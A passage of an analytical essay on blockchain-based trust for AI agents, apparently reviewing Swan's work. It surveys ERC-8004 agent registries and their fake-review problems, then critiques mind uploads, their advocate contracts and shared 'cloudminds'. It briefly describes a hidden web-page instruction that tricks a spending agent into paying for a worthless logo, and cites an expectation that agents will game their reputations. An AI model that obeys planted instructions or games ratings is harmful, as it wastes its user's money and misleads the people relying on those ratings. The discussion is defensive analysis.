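The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found 173,473 agents registered on the three blockchains up to 13 May, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours of the launch, and could retrieve readable descriptions for 72. In October the unofficial tracker ASPERN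 counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable description.

The reputation records were no better. In the original proposal, an agent had to authorise clients before they could leave feedback, which kept strangers out but gave the agent some control over its reviewers. In the live version, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can leave feedback, even if they haven't used the agent, and an owner can avoid this restriction by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found no evidence of a payment or a task behind at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain.

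The registry's built-in summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and each rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, or about 155,000 in total, so a single rating of −155,000 would bring its average down to roughly zero. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

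Xiong and colleagues also traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base as probable members of coordinated groups. Shared funding does not prove fraud, since one company might pay for several honest reviewers. But some groups also gave long series of agents the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

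The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this. They warn in the specification that fake reviewers can distort an unfiltered average, and they leave clients and outside services to decide which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for rating reviewers does not exist yet. Independent validation could provide better evidence, but they found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

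Even honest ratings can go out of date. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the language model behind an agent is not part of its registered signature. An owner could earn a good reputation with one model, then switch to another that behaves differently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its model or software version, its operator and its permitted tasks.

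Swan hoped that institutions could keep AIs safe whatever their motives, and Ruan (2026) takes a similar view in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Ruan expects agents to game their reputations unless institutions enforce the rules, and proposes a separation of powers for AI agents. One branch would set the rules for a task, another would do the work, and a third would check the results before anybody could use them. Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token are part of the plan, and illustrates the design with a hypothetical case. The third branch would also have to recognise bad work, a job that Swan did not assign to anyone.

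Zhu, Li and colleagues give blockchains a smaller role in their August 2026 survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. They describe the technology as a shared trust layer between organisations and say that agents still need their own security. Like Buterin in 2013, they distinguish proof that a message was recorded from proof that it is true, and they add that several agents can agree and still be wrong.

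For example, a contract could hold Ana's agent to a budget of $20 for a logo and let her withdraw its permission to spend. But if a hidden instruction on a web page tricks the agent into paying $19 for a worthless logo, the contract allows the payment because it is within the budget. To catch such mistakes, Zhu and colleagues rely on defences outside the blockchain, such as software that checks whether each action serves the user's original goal.

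## From uploaded copies to joined minds, 2015 to 2026

A program that spends $20 on Ana's behalf only carries out a task for her. Swan also wanted people to build programs from records of their own minds. These programs would act as the person would, and might one day be that person. In *Blockchain Thinking* she discusses the records first.

### Logging a mind

A personal thinking chain is a running log of a person's thoughts, feelings and experiences. The data could come from sources ranging from wearable devices to electrodes in the brain. As with brain maps, the blockchain would hold only pointers, ownership records and rules about who may open each file.

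Swan suggests that doctors might restore memories that a patient lost in a stroke, heirs could inherit the log, and owners could earn money by sharing their data with medical researchers. Suppose Ana charges a sleep laboratory $5 to read her mood logs for March. A smart contract could take the money, release a key to those files and record that the laboratory opened them. If Ana withdrew her permission in April, the contract would release no more keys, but the laboratory might already have copied the March files.

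*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) argues that ordinary consent rules do not suit brain data, partly because a leak is irreversible and people cannot meaningfully agree to everything that others might infer from the data. The review also describes systems much like Swan's, with encrypted files off the blockchain and smart contracts that enforce consent, but for brain-computer interfaces these are still early research prototypes. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) considers spreading the brain signals themselves across a blockchain's computers and warns that this scales badly to large volumes of data, which supports Swan's choice to keep the files off the blockchain.

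### A copy that goes to work

The next step is to assemble a "digital you". According to IEET's summary of Swan's talk, software would eventually crawl the web for a person's photos, profiles, forum comments and publications, and infer her values and goals from them. Brain scans and thinking chains could come later. The owner would then switch the copy on, at first for guided tasks and then with more autonomy as she approved it. A digital Ana might start by drafting emails for Ana to check, and eventually take on logo projects alone and pay for its computing out of its earnings. It would then be a DAC in Swan's sense. The copy would periodically merge its experiences back into the original, whom Swan calls "you prime".

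A copy made from online traces would probably be a poor one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Swan cites a claim that copying a person's memories and thought patterns might be enough to give a "mindclone" the same cognitive status as the brain. Even if that is true, Ana's posts and photos contain only a small part of her memories.

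Merging is difficult even with a perfect copy. Swan writes that it will need special algorithms and suggests hashing and version control. Version control software merges two versions of a file by comparing both with their last common version. If only one side has changed a line, the software keeps the change. If both have changed it differently, somebody has to choose. Suppose the copy spends a week arguing with Ben about an invoice and comes to distrust him, while the original Ana spends the same week becoming his friend. The merged Ana could keep both sets of memories, but the software would still need a way to determine whether she trusts Ben. Rejecting one version, as the miners rejected Ana's payment to Carol, works for coins because only one payment can count, but both of Ana's weeks happened.

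It is also unclear whether the copy is a person or property. Swan writes that mindfiles could be "just like any other smart contract", with an owner on record, but she also wants uploads to feel secure about their survival and growth. If the copy is property, Ana can keep the money it earns and delete it when she likes. If it is a person, she may owe it wages, and she would need its consent to a merger that might end its separate life. Software could carry out either arrangement, so the choice would have to come from law or ethics.

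### Advocates for an upload

Swan's advocates are smart contracts that people set up in advance to protect their interests later. Living people could use one if age or illness left them unable to manage their affairs. An upload would have a greater need for one, because whoever runs its computer controls everything it experiences. Swan wants the contract to "exercise control over the physical parameters of your reality" by regularly confirming the settings on which the upload runs and by making backups in several places. In her example, the contract reports, "You are running on the current standard, Windows 36." It would look up the latest standards for storing and running digital minds from an oracle, which she imagines as a future Wikipedia.

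The contract also needs accurate information about how the upload is running, which is harder to get. Suppose Ana's upload pays a company to run it at normal speed. The company runs it at half speed, sells the spare capacity and reports that all is well. Nothing feels slow to the upload, because its thoughts and its sense of time have slowed together. After 60 calendar days it has lived through only 30, but the company also controls the dates it sees. An outside inspector could detect this, and the contract could then stop paying and start a backup elsewhere, but it could not make the first company delete its copy.

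Swan said in 2015 that somebody still had to establish trustworthy oracles, but she did not say who would be responsible if one was wrong. If an oracle approved a faulty backup format, many uploads might lose memories before anybody noticed. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* is about the brain data of living people, but one of its ideas would help here. Companies that hold such data would owe their users enforceable duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do. A victim could then sue, but would depend on the court rather than the blockchain for protection.

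Swan also doesn't say who may amend an advocate's terms. Oracles could update the technical standards, but not Ana's wishes. If nobody can change the contract (Swan counted this as a strength of smart contracts), it might keep restoring an upload that no longer wants to live. If the upload can change it, so can anyone who hacks or threatens the upload, and an advocate is supposed to protect against such people. Ana could appoint trustees, but then she would be relying on people again.

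### How far copying had come by 2026

Nobody has come close to uploading a person. To map a brain in enough detail, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace the neurons with software. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on zebrafish larvae at about $100 a neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

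This method would also rule out merging. Ana would have to die before anyone could copy her, so no "you prime" would be left to receive the copy's experiences.

A map does not show how the neurons behave, either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to see each spike, the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal. Stanford's Digital Brain Project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners cannot pick out single neurons. Scientists may learn a lot from the model about human brains in general, but it will not be a copy of any individual's brain.

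In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. A simplified model of about 140,000 neurons sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "groom", to a virtual body whose controllers can already perform those actions. Engineers chose by hand how the signals affect the body, and learning is largely missing. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a commentary on the announcement, points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) would produce much the same video.

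Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Walking like a fly is therefore weak evidence of having a fly's brain. For the same reason, convincing emails from a digital Ana would be weak evidence of an upload.

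### Joining a cloudmind

In *The Future of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2016), Swan turned from copying one mind to connecting several. She expected people to adopt brain-computer interfaces in stages of increasing complexity and risk, first for health tracking, then for information and entertainment, and finally for self-actualization. People might also sell their brains' unused processing cycles. But a brain, unlike a laptop, has no gauge of how much of its capacity is idle, and it stays busy even at rest. Someone who sold apparently idle brain time might therefore lose useful mental activity, such as remembering where she left something.

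Her larger idea is the cloudmind, in which several minds, human or machine, join over the internet to solve problems, generate ideas, create something or have fun. She lists some conditions people would need to feel comfortable joining: privacy, security, reversibility and keeping their personal identity. Blockchains would help with security and coordination, and record who deserves credit for what.

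Existing links between brains are much simpler. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* describes an experiment in which Grau and colleagues used the electrical activity of one person's brain to detect her intention to move, sent the signal over the internet, and used magnetic pulses to make another person see flashes of light. A later system, BrainNet, let several people make a decision together through such signals. These experiments send a few simple choices, whereas a cloudmind would need to share ideas.

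A group also raises problems that the brain-as-corporation did not. The parts of one brain share a body and a future, so Swan could assume that they would mostly cooperate. Ana and Ben have separate lives, and may want to split the profits differently or leave at different times. Their requirements can also conflict. For example, paying Ana for an idea reduces her privacy, because the network has to record that it came from her. She can disconnect whenever she likes, but she and the others will still have each other's ideas, and the blockchain will keep the record of them.

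Swan's later work made the cloudmind more practical and less like a mind. In *Smart Network Field Theory*, Swan and dos Santos (2018) use the word for networks that coordinate industrial robots. They also suggest a "Deep Thinkers Registry" to license advanced AI systems, with a Computational Ethics Review Board that might review the licences every year. The board would supply the judge that Swan's argument for friendly AI lacked, though they offer it only as a far-future example. By 2019 Swan was proposing that people lend a cloudmind only part of their mental resources and keep a running account with the other members, so that only the final balance goes on the blockchain. She also explained that "mind" here generally means something that can process information, and need not have consciousness or free will. By that definition, a cloudmind could be a group of people and programs working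 together online, which is much easier to build than joined minds and raises fewer questions about personal identity.

### Credit for a shared thought

Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, a group of ethicists based mainly at Oxford, gave the most detailed reply to Swan's cloudminds in *Decentralising the Self* (2024), which cites her 2015 and 2016 papers. They imagine CliMind, a network of climate researchers whose brains are connected to an AI. The AI combines their thoughts into a single interpretation of the data, and a new insight appears that none of them had alone.

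On a blockchain, each researcher's contributions could carry an identifier that she controls and can keep anonymous. Lyreskog and colleagues think this is an improvement on a network that belongs to a big technology company. Members could show which data came from them, and no company could absorb their work without leaving a record of who contributed it. But that record would not show how much each contribution mattered to the final idea.

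Suppose the insight is worth $30 and needs three things: a thought from Ana, a thought from Ben and the AI's way of combining them. Each contributor can claim credit for the full $30, and these claims total $90. Paying each $10 seems fair, but nothing in the record requires it. In more complicated cases, economists can average what a member adds to every possible smaller group. Ten researchers and an AI can form 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, counting the empty one, and the record shows the thoughts of only one of those groups.

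CliMind also raises the question of whether the network is a collection of people or a new entity. Swan answered in 2016 with "identity multiplicity", in which a person might take part through her biological brain, one or more digital selves, or some combination. Identities might become so easy to copy and share that "it no longer makes sense to think in terms of distinct entities". This is hard to reconcile with her own condition that members keep their personal identity.

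Lyreskog and colleagues object that Swan does not make clear whether she means several real selves or several ways of expressing one. Suppose, for example, that Ana joins a group through three digital selves, and one of them steals Ben's work. If they are three ways of being Ana, she is responsible for the theft and should have one vote in the group. If they are three people, the other two are innocent and all three should have a vote, but then anybody could outvote the others by making enough copies of herself.

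They add that decentralisation could make the identity problem worse. Autonomy, responsibility and privacy all depend on knowing whose they are, so splitting up the self would split them too. A decentralised network also processes a thought in many places at once, which makes it harder to say where and when somebody had it. The first point is persuasive, but it also applies to a CliMind on one company's server. The second seems weaker, since storing copies of an email in several data centres doesn't make anyone doubt who wrote it.

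The same uncertainty affects their discussion of sovereignty, by which they mean autonomy, authenticity and ownership of one's thoughts. A network's rules might secretly give some members' preferences more weight. Decentralisation can prevent any single party from controlling the traffic, but it doesn't determine whose autonomy counts if the members are no longer clearly separate. Privacy raises a similar problem, because encryption can keep strangers out of Ana's thoughts, but she has chosen to share them with Ben. Lyreskog and colleagues compare this to a confidence between friends, which is private in a different sense from a thought that nobody else has heard.

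Records help most with determining responsibility. In another of their examples, people in a network discover a cheap alternative to penicillin, and the same line of thought later leads to a bioweapon. If the identifiers can be traced to real people, investigators could clear a member who left after the penicillin work. They still could not tell which of the others knew what they were helping to make, or how much each had contributed. If the identifiers are anonymous, investigators may not find anybody, so the anonymity that protects Ana's privacy could also protect the people who made the bioweapon.

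*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) raises the same problem for soldiers whose brains are linked in battle and asks whether responsibility should be collective. Lyreskog and Zohny had argued in *Merging Minds* (2023) that the leading accounts of collective agency and responsibility do not describe such networks well. A court could fine a whole network, as it fines a company, without working out who thought what. But the fine would also fall on members who did not know the group was designing a weapon.
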